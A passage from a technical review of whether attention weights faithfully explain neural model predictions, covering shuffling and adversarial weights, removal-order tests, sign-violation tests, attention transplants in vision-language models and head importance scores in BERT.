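The three-token head from the worked example shows why. Its weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and its output was 1.3. Shuffling the weights to 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 gives $0.1 + 1.8 - 0.6$, which is also 1.3. Token 2's contribution doubles and token 1's falls from 0.6 to 0.1, but the changes across the three tokens cancel. Under the original weights, removing token 2 without renormalising still lowers the output by 0.9.

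In a long text, changes to the attention weights can cancel out in many ways. An average IMDB review has 179 tokens, so 178 weights can vary freely, and fixing the output probability removes only one of those degrees of freedom. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, make much the same objection. They are not surprised that a search with so much freedom finds alternative weights, especially when it can choose them separately for each text. In their view, an attention map offers *an* explanation, and the existence of others does not refute it. Jain and Wallace allow for this reading, but think a model with several plausible explanations should highlight all of them.

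Sometimes the alternative weights select the same content from another part of the text. One of the question-answering examples asks where Sandra is, and the text states that both John and Sandra travelled to the garden. Wiegreffe and Pinter observe that the adversarial weights in these examples moved to another occurrence of the correct word. The model gave the same answer because it used the same word from elsewhere in the text, so the unchanged answer is hardly evidence that attention played no part.

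Results from random shuffling are harder to dismiss than results from a search, because the changes in weights are unlikely to cancel out by luck across 100 shuffles. If most shuffles leave the prediction unchanged, either the output is saturated or the states all push it in roughly the same direction. Bastings and Filippova cite Mohankumar and colleagues (2020), who found that LSTM states within a text are very similar to each other. With near-identical states, the model could have attended almost anywhere with the same result. Mohankumar and colleagues also found that training the model to make its states more diverse made its decisions flip more easily when weights were removed.

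### Whether the model needs attention

Wiegreffe and Pinter found the correlation experiments convincing but objected to how Jain and Wallace replaced the attention weights. In a trained model, one component computes the weights, and the layers around it have learned to work with its output. Jain and Wallace set the weights independently of that component, so no actual model produced the alternatives they found. Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed four tests of their own, using BiLSTM classifiers on six of the datasets Jain and Wallace had used.

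The first test used a version of each classifier trained with uniform attention, which gives every word the same weight. Another test took the weights from a trained BiLSTM and used them in a simpler word-level network, which processes each word without access to its neighbours. The scores below are F1, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.

| Task | BiLSTM, learned weights | BiLSTM, uniform weights | Word-level, uniform weights | Word-level, own weights | Word-level, BiLSTM's weights | Word-level, adversary's weights |
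|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| IMDB | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |
| Film sentences (SST) | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| AG News | 0.964 | 0.960 | – | – | – | – |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.942 | 0.934 | – | – | – | – |

On the two news tasks, using uniform weights lowered the score by less than 0.01. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it" and excluded both tasks from the remaining tests. One was 20 Newsgroups, where the earlier correlations had been lowest. But the uniform model was trained separately, so its success shows that a model can do the task without learned attention weights, not that a BiLSTM trained with them makes no use of them.

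Next they trained eight BiLSTMs that differed only in their random starting values. The attention weights were similar across the eight models on the film sentences, but varied widely for patients without diabetes. It is therefore less remarkable that a search can find very different weights for those patients, since ordinary retraining also changes the weights a lot.

In the word-level network, the BiLSTM's weights scored higher on all four tasks than the weights the network learned for itself, which in turn scored higher than uniform weights. The gap between the BiLSTM's weights and uniform weights was small on the film sentences (0.824 against 0.812) and large on diabetes (0.753 against 0.404). Wiegreffe and Pinter infer that the BiLSTM's weights are not arbitrary and contain some measure of word importance that carries over between models.

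The gain may also arise because the BiLSTM computes its weights after processing the whole text, so the weights may reveal the label. Bai, Liang and colleagues (2021) showed in *Why Attentions May Not Be Interpretable?* that this can happen. They trained a classifier on IMDB whose attention could reach only the first five words of a review and four filler tokens, "A", "B", "C" and "D", which were the same in every review. The model put 68.0% of the weight on "A" in positive reviews and 93.4% on the other three fillers in negative reviews. The fillers contain no information about the review, so their weights encoded the label. A word-level network could use such weights to predict the label even if the weighted words were unimportant.

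For the fourth test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a whole model to match the original's predictions while keeping its attention weights far from the original's. They found such models for these tasks, but the weights were less extreme than those found separately for each text. When used in the word-level network, these weights did worse than uniform weights on both film datasets. On anaemia they did as well as the original weights (0.932 against 0.931), so the test gives no reason to prefer the original weights for that task.

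A second model with different attention weights is evidence about what training could have produced. The first model may still depend on its own weights, so Bastings and Filippova seem too quick to take these models as a sign that attention is not always faithful.

### What an experimenter can hold fixed

Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten (2020), in *Why Attention is Not Explanation*, went further than either side and argued that attention layers over text cannot provide causal explanations. They use the interventionist account from the philosophy of science, which explains an effect by how it would change under interventions on its causes. These interventions must be surgical, which means roughly that the experimenter sets one variable directly, overriding whatever normally determines it, and that any effect on the outcome passes through that variable. Where surgical intervention fails, they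 argue, only non-causal explanations remain.

The 2019 experiments hold different things fixed:

| Experiment | Parameters | States | Attention weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient at the words | Fixed | Change slightly | Fixed |
| Leave-one-out in a BiLSTM | Fixed | Change | Recomputed |
| Shuffled or adversarial weights | Fixed | Fixed | Replaced |
| Training with uniform weights | Retrained | Change | Uniform |
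| Training an adversarial model | Retrained | Change | Retrained |

In a BiLSTM classifier, the words determine the states, the states determine the attention logits, and the logits determine the weights. The weights and states determine the weighted sum, which determines the prediction. When Jain and Wallace overwrote the weights, everything upstream stayed the same, and only the weighted sum and the prediction could change. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) treats a network's computation graph as its full causal graph, so there is no hidden variable for the intervention to disturb. Replacing the whole distribution therefore seems surgical, and the claim that nobody can intervene surgically on attention is too strong.

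The objection is stronger against claims about a single weight, because the weights must sum to 1. It is also stronger against claims about "attention to the word *waste*", because the state at that position also reflects the surrounding words. In a transformer, changing the attention weights in one layer changes the states in the next, which changes the later attention weights. An experimenter can let these later weights change or hold them fixed, and will measure a different effect in each case.

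A surgical intervention is meant to break the link between the weights and the component that computes them, which is what Wiegreffe and Pinter object to. Their alternative, retraining the model, is much less surgical because it also changes the states and the parameters. But they are right to question how far the result can be trusted. Bai and colleagues note that the later layers train only on the pairings of weights and inputs that the attention mechanism selects. After a shuffle, those layers receive pairings unlike any in training. The effect is well defined, but it may not be good evidence of how the model works on ordinary inputs, so a surgical intervention can fail the validity condition of Madsen and colleagues.

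### The choice of task and tool

Most of this dispute was about classifiers that read a single text, where attention may not do much. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that uniform weights severely damage a translation model, while random weights hardly affect text classification. So results from classifiers may not apply to tasks that depend on attention.

The 2019 data support this only in part. Jain and Wallace included tasks with two texts, but the correlations were no better, at 0.20 for questions about CNN articles and about 0.4 for inference. But Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that shuffling the weights did disturb the answers to the CNN questions. The task seems to matter more for whether the weights affect the output than for whether they rank the words correctly.

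Bastings and Filippova also question the use of attention to rank words. The usual aim is to tell a developer which input words mattered for a prediction, and saliency methods are designed to do that. These include multiplying each word's embedding by its gradient, integrated gradients, and deleting words. They cover the whole computation from the words to the output, while an attention weight covers one step in the middle. Attention is not much easier to obtain, since a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass. Even in translation, where the practice of displaying attention began, Ding and colleagues (2019) got better word alignments from saliency than from attention.

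Pruthi and colleagues (2020) trained models to put little attention on a chosen set of words while still relying on those words. That is a serious failure for anyone using attention weights to check whether a classifier uses words it shouldn't.

A list of saliency scores, one per word, can't show how words interact, and some saliency methods give unreliable results. Bastings and Filippova also accept that it is legitimate to ask what attention does inside a model. Their argument is persuasive for ranking input words, but a word's saliency score can't show what would happen if a head attended somewhere else.

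### Adding attention to function words

Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, extended the test to language models, using GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two LLaMA-3.2 models, all small by current standards. They hypothesized that articles, prepositions and punctuation help a model carry context across a sentence. If so, more attention to those tokens should help.

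They added a constant $\delta$ to the attention logit of every such token, in every layer and head:

$$A'_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij} + B_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_{im} + B_m}}, \qquad B_j = \begin{cases}\delta & \text{if token } j \text{ is a function token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

The weights still sum to 1, which avoids one problem with editing them by hand. Before looking at the results, Dangal and Shakya checked that attention had moved. With $\delta = 2$, the mean weight on function tokens five positions back rose from 0.0113 to 0.0131 in OPT-1.3B, a relative increase of 16%, and from 0.0112 to 0.0139 in the smaller LLaMA model, a relative increase of 24%.

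The increases are small for a bias that multiplies a function token's weight relative to a non-function token's by $e^2$, or about 7.4. Within a single row of weights, a rise of only 16 to 24% would mean that function tokens already held around 80% of the attention. The average may hide large differences between heads.

GPT-2 and the smaller LLaMA model showed no significant improvement. The larger LLaMA model got worse by up to 5.03 percentage points, but that result comes from two random seeds. OPT-1.3B improved by 1.6 points on average at distances of 10 to 30 tokens and got slightly worse beyond that, so the net effect was about zero. Dangal and Shakya conclude that mean attention mostly reflects a computation that happens elsewhere, and that function tokens matter because of what their states contain.

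That conclusion is stronger than the evidence supports. The reported outcome is a change in "degradation", which the paper's methods section defines only as the fall in attention weight with distance, so it is unclear how directly these figures measure the model's predictions. The check that attention had moved covered a distance of five tokens, but many of the null results are for distances of 40 to 90. A bias applied to every head at once could also help in some heads and hurt in others. The null result is evidence against one way of increasing attention to function words, but not evidence that particular attention connections have no causal role.

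A second experiment gave the models four facts about people with invented names and tested whether they ranked the right name above the other three. At a distance of 80 tokens, mean attention was 92% lower than at five tokens in GPT-2, 90% lower in the smaller LLaMA model and 82% lower in OPT-1.3B. The models succeeded in 10%, 58.5% and 84% of trials, respectively. OPT lost less attention than LLaMA and retrieved more, as the fall in attention would predict, although Dangal and Shakya interpret the gap as the opposite. With only three models, which differ in size and design, the pattern proves little either way. LLaMA and OPT also succeeded more often at longer distances, even as attention fell. This supports Dangal and Shakya's view better, although the spacing between the facts changed as well.

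### Transplanting attention in vision-language models

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) used a more controlled intervention in *Beyond Visual Memory*. They studied models that generate a short run of continuous vectors, called latent tokens, before answering a question about an image. Latent tokens raise accuracy, and in some of these models attention to the image is more concentrated while generating them than while answering. This more concentrated attention might explain the higher accuracy.

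To test this, Guo and colleagues selected questions from V\*, a benchmark of fine visual detail, that a model answered correctly with latent tokens but wrongly without them. They ran the model without latent tokens and changed how the answer tokens distributed their attention over the image, in the layers where the difference in concentration had been largest. They kept the total weight on the image the same, so the total weight on the text didn't change either.

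The experiment compared three replacement distributions. The transplant used the model's own attention from the latent tokens, the control placed equally concentrated attention at random locations, and the oracle placed the attention on the part of the image the question was about. The table gives the share of questions each one recovered, with 95% intervals. MVH is the paper's own training method, in supervised and reinforcement-learning versions, and ILVR is an earlier method.

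| Model | Questions | Transplant | Random locations | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVH, supervised | 45 | 47% (33–62) | 42% (28–56) | 60% (46–73) |
| MVH, reinforcement learning | 18 | 39% (17–61) | 33% (13–56) | 56% (33–78) |
| ILVR, first stage | 78 | 36% (26–47) | 33% (23–44) | 49% (38–60) |

Changing only the distribution of attention over the image corrected more than a third of the answers, but directing attention to random locations, as a control, corrected nearly as many. The differences were 3 to 6 points, and all their intervals include zero. The corrections are therefore not good evidence that the model's attention had located the right place. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the samples are too small to show that location makes no difference.

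Even the random control may make attention look more important than it is. Without latent tokens, the model had answered all of these questions wrongly, so an intervention could only raise the score. The paper puts chance at 25% on its multiple-choice benchmarks, so scrambling the answers would by itself correct roughly a quarter of them. Counting how many correct answers the same change makes wrong would help to separate a real benefit from disruption.

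The oracle failed on 40 to 51% of the questions, so directing attention to the right region in those layers is often not enough. The oracle left other layers and the total weight on the image unchanged, and either could matter. The two learned markers that surround the latent tokens seem to matter more. On V\*, keeping the markers and dropping the latent tokens preserved every correct answer that these three models had gained, although this test used smaller sets of 18, 7 and 48 questions.

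Choosing specific heads gives a clearer result. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) compares fine-tuned versions of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B with the original on 1,000 test items. In one version, fine-tuning had raised accuracy by 28.9 percentage points. Giving a selected set of its heads the original model's attention removed 35 to 42% of that gain, depending on the random seed, and giving the original model the fine-tuned attention recovered 39 to 43%. Random sets of heads gave between −5% and 8%, so the effect depended on the choice of heads. It also depended on the training. In another version, which had gained 34.8 points, restoring the original attention removed only 13 to 17%, while the reverse transplant recovered 35 to 51%. The fine-tuned attention was enough to give the original model a good part of the improvement, but the fine-tuned model could keep most of its improvement without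 it.

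## Removing attended items by weight, by gradient and by their product

Replacing a whole attention distribution shows whether the output depends on that particular distribution, but people usually read attention weights as a ranking of individual words. One can test a ranking by removing its top items and checking whether the output changes after fewer removals than with another ranking. Serrano and Smith (2019) did this in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, at about the same time as Jain and Wallace's work, and one of the rankings they compared with attention weights was weight times gradient. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, tested whether such scores have the right sign.

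### The classifiers and the removal

Serrano and Smith trained 24 text classifiers, one for each combination of two architectures, three encoder options and four datasets. Each classifier ends in an attention layer, then a linear layer, then a softmax over the classes. The hierarchical attention networks apply attention first to the words of each sentence and then to the resulting sentence vectors. The flat networks apply attention once to all the words of the document. Before the final attention layer, a recurrent encoder mixes information across the whole sequence, and a convolutional encoder mixes in only two neighbours on each side. The third option has no encoder.

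| Dataset | Task | Classes | Average words | Average sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | Topic of a question | 10 | 104 | 6.2 |
| IMDB | Film rating | 10 | 395 | 16.2 |
| Amazon | Product rating | 5 | 73 | 4.3 |
| Yelp | Business rating | 5 | 125 | 7.0 |

All the tests are on the final attention layer, so the items are sentences in the hierarchical models and words in the flat ones. To remove an item, Serrano and Smith set its weight to zero, renormalised the remaining weights and reran only the classification layer. They renormalised because the document vector would otherwise shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

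This is a less demanding test than Jain and Wallace's because the weights only have to rank the vectors that enter the attention layer, whatever the encoder has already done to them, and not the original words.

### Removing one item

The first test compared the item with the largest weight against another item chosen at random. Removing the top item nearly always changed the output distribution more. In the exceptions, the two items usually had similar weights, and the difference in their effects was close to zero.

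The results so far favour attention, but removing the top item often affected the output only slightly more than removing a random item, even when the top item's weight was more than 0.4 higher. In the hierarchical models with recurrent encoders, removing the top sentence changed the predicted class for only about 9 to 14% of documents, depending on the dataset. In 1 to 3% of documents, removing the random sentence changed the class when removing the top one did not.

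Most of these documents have ten sentences or fewer, so it is surprising that the most attended sentence so rarely determines the class. Serrano and Smith suggest that the evidence is spread out. For example, a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any of which would be enough to classify it. Removing one item can't distinguish an unimportant item from a redundant one, so Serrano and Smith then removed several.

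### Removing items until the decision flips

If a ranking is good, removing items from the top should change the decision quickly. Serrano and Smith compared four orders:

1. attention weight, largest first;
2. the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight, largest first;
3. the product of weight and gradient, largest first;
4. random.

The ideal comparison would be with the smallest set of items whose removal changes the decision, but finding that set requires trying every subset. Comparing removal by weight with removal by gradient, or by the product of the two, takes less computation. If one of these other orders repeatedly changes the decision with fewer removals, removing items by weight has not found the smallest set.

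In the 16 models with encoders, the weight order usually needed fewer removals to flip the decision than the random order, but considerably more than the gradient and product orders. In each of these models, the gradient order needed fewer removals than the weight order on at least 1.6 times as many documents as it needed more. In ten of them, it needed fewer on over half of all the test documents. The product order often needed slightly fewer removals than the gradient order.

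The orders also differ near the top of the ranking, where a reader of a heatmap would look. By the time the decision flipped, removing items by gradient or by product had typically removed about 0.25 less of the total attention weight than removing them by weight. So many of the items removed early in the weight order had high weights but weren't supporting the decision.

How well the gradient works on its own depends on how many items are removed. In all 24 models, removing the single item with the highest product flipped more decisions than removing the one with the highest weight. Removing the item with the highest gradient flipped fewer decisions than removing the one with the highest weight in 14 of the models. An item can have a large gradient but almost no weight, and removing it then does almost nothing. When more items are removed, the gradient order catches up.

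### Why the product does well here

Because a linear layer follows the attention layer in these classifiers, one can work out which order should win. Take two classes, and let $m$ be the predicted class's score minus the other's. Write $b$ for the difference in bias and $g_j$ for the amount that item $j$ adds to $m$ per unit of attention weight. Then $m = b + \sum_j a_j g_j$, and the decision flips when $m$ falls below zero. After removing a set $J$ and renormalising,

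$$m_J = \frac{\sum_{j \notin J} a_j\,(g_j + b)}{1 - a_J}$$

where $a_J$ is the total weight on the set. The denominator is always positive, so only the numerator decides whether the class changes. The quickest way to make the numerator negative is to remove the items with the largest $a_j(g_j + b)$ first. If $b$ is zero, this is *exactly* the product order, and no other order can flip the decision with fewer removals.

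With five or ten classes the result is only approximate, because the gradient of the predicted class's probability averages over all the rival classes. The bias also makes the result less exact. But the product has a large advantage in this test, so it would have been more surprising if the weights had done better.

The same algebra helps explain why the gradient does nearly as well. With two classes, removing the item with the largest $g_j$ can never raise the weighted average of the remaining items, so each removal in gradient order moves the score towards a flip or leaves it unchanged. Removing items in weight order can raise the average. Suppose the classifier in the three-token example answers "positive" whenever $y$ is above 1. The weight order removes token 1 first, which raises $y$ from 1.3 to 1.75, and the decision doesn't change until token 2 is also removed. The gradient and product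 orders both remove token 2 first, which lowers $y$ to 0.57 and flips the decision.

Removing items by weight takes away evidence for and against the predicted class alike, and the effects partly cancel.

### Why encoders spread the evidence

Under every removal order, many models changed their decision only after a surprisingly large number of removals. The flat networks attend over up to several hundred words, most with tiny weights, yet those with a recurrent encoder often kept the same decision until most of the words had been removed. In some cases, the decision for the median document changed only after nearly all its items were gone. These figures exclude documents whose class stayed the same even when Serrano and Smith replaced the attention layer's output with zeros.

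It took fewer removals to flip a decision when the encoder mixed less context. The flat networks' decisions flipped much sooner with convolutional encoders than with recurrent ones, and the fraction of items removed fell sharply with no encoder. In the models without encoders, ranking items by attention weight worked about as well as ranking them by gradient, or better, although ranking by the product of the two still often required the fewest removals.

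A recurrent encoder can copy the evidence from one word into the vectors at many positions. If a review contains the word "dreadful", the vectors around it may all indicate a bad review. Removing the position of "dreadful" then shifts its attention to vectors that contain much the same information, so the output hardly changes. The gradient at that position may accurately measure the effect of a small change in its weight, but it is a mistake to infer from the position's small effect that the word itself has a small effect.

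Some of the improvement without encoders arose because those models' decisions were easier to change by removing any items. Removing items in random order also flipped their decisions sooner, especially on Amazon reviews. The flat networks also lost 3 to 6 percentage points of accuracy without an encoder. Removing the encoder therefore changes how robust the classifier is as well as how much context each vector contains.

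Mohankumar and colleagues used the same removal test in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models* (2020) and found that decisions also flip sooner when an LSTM's states are more varied. Decisions about whether two sentences are paraphrases still flipped late, because that task requires the whole sentence. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM flipped early, because the model can't answer once the states for the answer words are gone.

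Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, compared five encoders and deleted words from the input instead of removing attention weights, so their test measures the effect of a word rather than of a weight. Deleting a word also stops the encoder from copying its information into other vectors, which makes redundancy between the vectors less of an obstacle. But the score belongs to a position after encoding, while the word is deleted before encoding, so the score can still differ from the effect of the deletion.

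The table gives the average fraction of words that had to be deleted to flip the decision, over five datasets and two kinds of attention. The last column is for models with an extra component, described below.

| Encoder | Weight | Gradient | Product | Product, with word scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.59 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.29 |
| LSTM | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.20 |
| GRU (a simpler recurrent network) | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.16 |
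| Convolutional | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| Feedforward | 0.41 | 0.21 | 0.17 | 0.15 |

For every encoder, removing items in order of the product worked at least as well as removing them by weight or by gradient. All three orders did worse for encoders that mix more context, and they did worst, or tied for worst, on BERT, the only transformer.

The extra component multiplies each attended vector by a learned score $s$ that depends only on the word, not its context, so the classifier receives $\sum_i \alpha_i s_i h_i$. Chrysostomou and Aletras added this to make the classifier rely less on information mixed between words. With the component, removing words in order of the product of weight and gradient flipped decisions after far fewer deletions, and results became much more similar across encoders, except for BERT.

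The attention weights alone improved less, and for the convolutional and feedforward encoders they got slightly worse. This is unsurprising, because the component moves part of each word's importance out of $\alpha_i$ and into $s_i$. The gradient with respect to $\alpha_i$ includes the factor $s_i$, so the product of weight and gradient still captures that part. The size of an attention weight therefore depends on what else the model multiplies the vector by.

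### Testing the sign

The removal orders reward a score for putting supporting evidence first, but they don't check whether an item with a positive score really supports the prediction. Liu and colleagues checked this directly. For each input, they took the item $x^*$ with the largest score in absolute value, removed it and recorded the change in the probability $f(x)_{\hat y}$ of the class $\hat y$ that the model had originally predicted:

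$$x^* = \arg\max_{x_i} |w(x_i)|, \qquad \Delta C = f(x)_{\hat y} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

$$\text{Violation} = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } w(x^*)\cdot\Delta C < 0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Removing an item with a positive score should lower the model's confidence, and removing one with a negative score should raise it. The violation rate is the share of inputs where the opposite happens.

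They applied the test to nine methods. Three work with any kind of attention: the attention weight, the weight times its gradient, and Kobayashi and colleagues' score, which is the weight times the length of the transformed input vector. Two others, input times gradient and integrated gradients, use gradients at the input. The other four are for transformers. Attention rollout multiplies the weights across layers, and partial LRP propagates the output score backwards to the heads of the last layer. Transformer attention attribution combines such propagated scores with attention gradients, and generic attention attribution combines weight-times-gradient scores from all the layers.

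Liu and colleagues averaged results over three kinds of removal to depend less on any one of them. They cut the item out of the input, set its attention weight to zero, or replaced it with a mask token (a vector of zeros for an image region). The study covered eight models and nine datasets, with tasks from sentiment analysis to answering questions about images.

An ablation separates what the gradient's sign contributes from what its size contributes. These are the violation rates:

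| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 (questions about images) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

An attention weight is never negative, so it cannot show that an item lowered the model's confidence. On VQA, removing the most attended item made the model more confident for 40% of questions. Liu and colleagues show a Yelp review that contains both "good service" and "horrible garbage". The model rated the review negative, but both phrases had positive attention weights.

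Multiplying the weight by the sign of the gradient doesn't change which item is selected, because the absolute scores are still the weights. It changes only the predicted direction of that item's effect. On Yelp this lowers the violation rate from 0.31 to 0.16. The gradient's sign is therefore wrong for about one in six of the most attended items, which is better than treating every effect as positive but still not very reliable.

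Multiplying the weight by the absolute gradient keeps every score positive, so any improvement must come from selecting a different item. The rate again falls by about half on Yelp, and by three quarters on AG News. Items with a large product are more likely to support the prediction than items with a large weight.

The full product selects the same items as the absolute version and adds the sign, which lowers the Yelp rate to 0.02. So the gradient's sign is wrong for 16% of the most attended items but only 2% of the items with the largest products. This difference is expected, because a first-order approximation is most likely to get the sign wrong when the predicted effect is close to zero, and the test picks the item whose predicted effect is furthest from zero. The 0.02 violation rate for top-ranked items may therefore not hold for the item ranked tenth.

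Some of the remaining violations may come from how items are removed rather than from errors in the approximation. Only one of the three removals acts directly on the attention weight, and cutting or masking a word also changes the encoder's output at other positions. If the remaining weights are renormalised to sum to 1, removing an item that supports the prediction less than average raises the prediction's score, as removing token 1 does in the worked example. Weight times gradient gives token 1 a positive attribution, which is correct for removal without renormalising but counts as a violation when the weights are renormalised.

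### What a correct order and sign leave out

A score can pass both tests and still be far from the size of the effect. In the worked example with a sigmoid, token 2 ranked first and had the right sign, so it would pass both tests even though its score was too small by a factor of 17. Cubing every score would also leave both results unchanged, since it preserves the order and the signs. Agreement in the sense of Madsen and colleagues requires comparing predicted changes with measured ones, which these experiments don't do.

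The number of removals needed to flip a decision depends on both the combined effect of the removed items and the model's initial confidence. Comparing several removal orders on the same document controls for that confidence, but it only compares the rankings and doesn't measure the size of the effects.

In Serrano and Smith's models, testing the size would not have been very informative anyway, because the class scores before the softmax are linear in the final attention weights. Weight times gradient therefore gives the exact effect on those scores of removing an item without renormalising the remaining weights.

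A method can also do well on measures of order while often getting the sign wrong. On two of the models that answer questions about images, raw attention weights had the wrong sign for about 40% of inputs, yet they did about as well as weight times gradient, or better, on two common measures of order. Liu and colleagues also found that such measures gave similar scores to explanations that passed the sign test and those that failed it. One possible reason is that these measures remove many items at once, so an error at the very top of the ranking has little effect on the result.

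### Depth and transformers

To see whether depth causes violations, Liu and colleagues increased the number of nonlinear layers in their recurrent and convolutional text classifiers. On both Yelp and SST, violation rates rose with depth for almost every method.

A single sigmoid can't cause a sign error, because it never reverses an effect. A sign error requires a small step toward removing an item to move the output one way and full removal to move it the other way. This can happen when several nonlinear layers combine evidence from different items, with more opportunities as the number of such layers grows.

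The average violation rates for transformers are much worse than for the other models:

| Method | Other attention models | Transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.425 | 0.468 |
| Attention weight | 0.309 | 0.454 |
| Weight × vector length | 0.244 | 0.423 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.069 | 0.287 |
| Input × gradient | 0.121 | 0.501 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.095 | 0.419 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.434 |
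| Partial LRP | – | 0.461 |
| Transformer attention attribution | – | 0.265 |
| Generic attention attribution | – | 0.212 |

In transformers, the attention weight is barely better than random scores. Weight times gradient improves on it but still fails for more than a quarter of inputs, and its ordering of the items is worse. Its rank correlation with measured importance is 0.131, compared with 0.360 for the raw weight. In the other models, the correlation is higher for weight times gradient, at 0.535 compared with 0.411.

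The two columns differ in more than architecture. The transformers, VisualBERT and LXMERT, answered questions about images, while most of the other results come from text. Weight times gradient also used only the last attention layer of each transformer, which leaves out everything that earlier layers moved between positions. Generic attention attribution includes those layers, and has the lowest violation rate (0.212) and the highest rank correlation (0.434). Some of the failure therefore seems to come from using a single layer rather than from multiplying weights by gradients.

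Later results on BERT support the same conclusion. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) scores words in fine-tuned BERT classifiers by the attention they receive from the classification token, the position from which BERT makes its prediction. One version averages the attention weights over all layers and heads. The other multiplies each weight by its gradient, with negative gradients set to zero, before averaging. Both scores are presented as Shapley values, which divide a total fairly among contributors, but under the paper's definition of the total they reduce to these averages.

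The table shows the average drop in the model's output for the explained class when Eggen and colleagues masked the top-scoring words. SHAP, the comparison method, estimates each word's contribution by running the model on many masked copies of the text.

| Score | SST-2 | IMDb | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.070 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| Attention from the classification token | 0.134 | 0.133 | 0.087 |
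| The same, times positive gradient | 0.227 | 0.236 | 0.144 |
| SHAP | 0.219 | 0.178 | 0.163 |

Including the gradient increased the drop by about 65 to 77%. The result was close to SHAP or better, and required only one forward and one backward pass. The choice of reading position mattered about as much as the gradient. Grad-SAM, which sums the same products over all layers and heads without singling out the classification token, reached only 0.152, 0.115 and 0.086, roughly the same as the plain weights from the classification token.

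Eggen and colleagues reject direct tests of the weights for much the same reasons as Wiegreffe and Pinter. Masking words avoids editing the weights, but it brings back the mismatch, because the scores are for attention connections and the intervention is on words. The experiment supports using the product of weight and gradient to find important words, which is a weaker claim than the one the gradient was supposed to justify.

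### Larger language models and the choice of replacement

In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared attention scores with gradient scores in seven language models of up to 8 billion parameters, but did not multiply the two. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest scores, removed or replaced the rest, and measured how much of the original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same size. A score's win rate is the share of random sets it beats, so 50% is no better than chance.

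When tokens were deleted, attention beat gradients in all seven models on short sentences about films, whereas gradients usually did better in Serrano and Smith's classifiers with encoders. In 18 of the 56 combinations of model, task and score, the tokens chosen by the score did worse than random ones. Most of these cases involved gradient scores that ranked function words at the start of the sentence highest.

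The results also depended on how the other tokens were removed. On an inference task, attention in a Llama-3.2 model had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted those tokens, but 42.6% when they replaced them with tokens from other texts. The gradient scores stayed at about 83% in both cases, so attention ranked slightly ahead of them with deletion and far behind with replacement. These win rates still only compare rankings.

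Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identify another source of unfair comparisons. Some tests keep each word at random with a probability equal to its score. If one method's scores average 0.6 and another's average 0.2, the first keeps three times as many words on average, and may look better for that reason alone. Huang and Chan raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that every method keeps the same expected number of words.

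Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, is close to weight times gradient. For each token, it multiplies the value vector by an attention-based weight, takes the dot product with the gradient at the attention output, and sets negative results to zero. With the softmax weight, this would be exactly the product from the worked example. They use a rescaled query-key score instead, because softmax weights are too concentrated on a few tokens for their purposes. On Llama and Mistral models, Grad-ELLM did well in tests that removed the high-scoring words, but no method was consistently best in tests that kept only those words.

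They also run each test in two ways. In the first, the model recomputes its attention weights after the words change, so it can compensate by attending elsewhere. In the second, the weights stay fixed at their values for the original text, and only the content at each position changes. The second is closer to what weight times gradient estimates, because no other position gains attention when one loses its content. But blanking a word at the input changes the values it supplies to every later layer, while the gradient at one attention weight describes a change in that layer alone.

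## Scoring heads and connections in BERT

BERT-base has 12 layers of 12 attention heads, which compute about 2.4 million attention weights on a text of 128 tokens. Researchers have scored both heads and individual connections. Head scores are easier to compare with the effects they are supposed to estimate, because removing each head in turn takes only 144 runs of the model, while removing each connection would take about 2.4 million.

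### A gate on each head

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $\xi_h$. The gate is normally 1, and setting it to 0 removes the head. They scored a head by the gradient of the loss $\mathcal{L}$ (the model's error on a text with a known answer) at the gate, ignoring its sign and averaging over texts:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

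This is the weight-times-gradient score in another form. The gated output at position $i$ is $\xi_h \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, so changing the gate changes all the head's attention weights in the same proportion. If $u_i$ is the gradient of the loss at the head's output, then at $\xi_h = 1$

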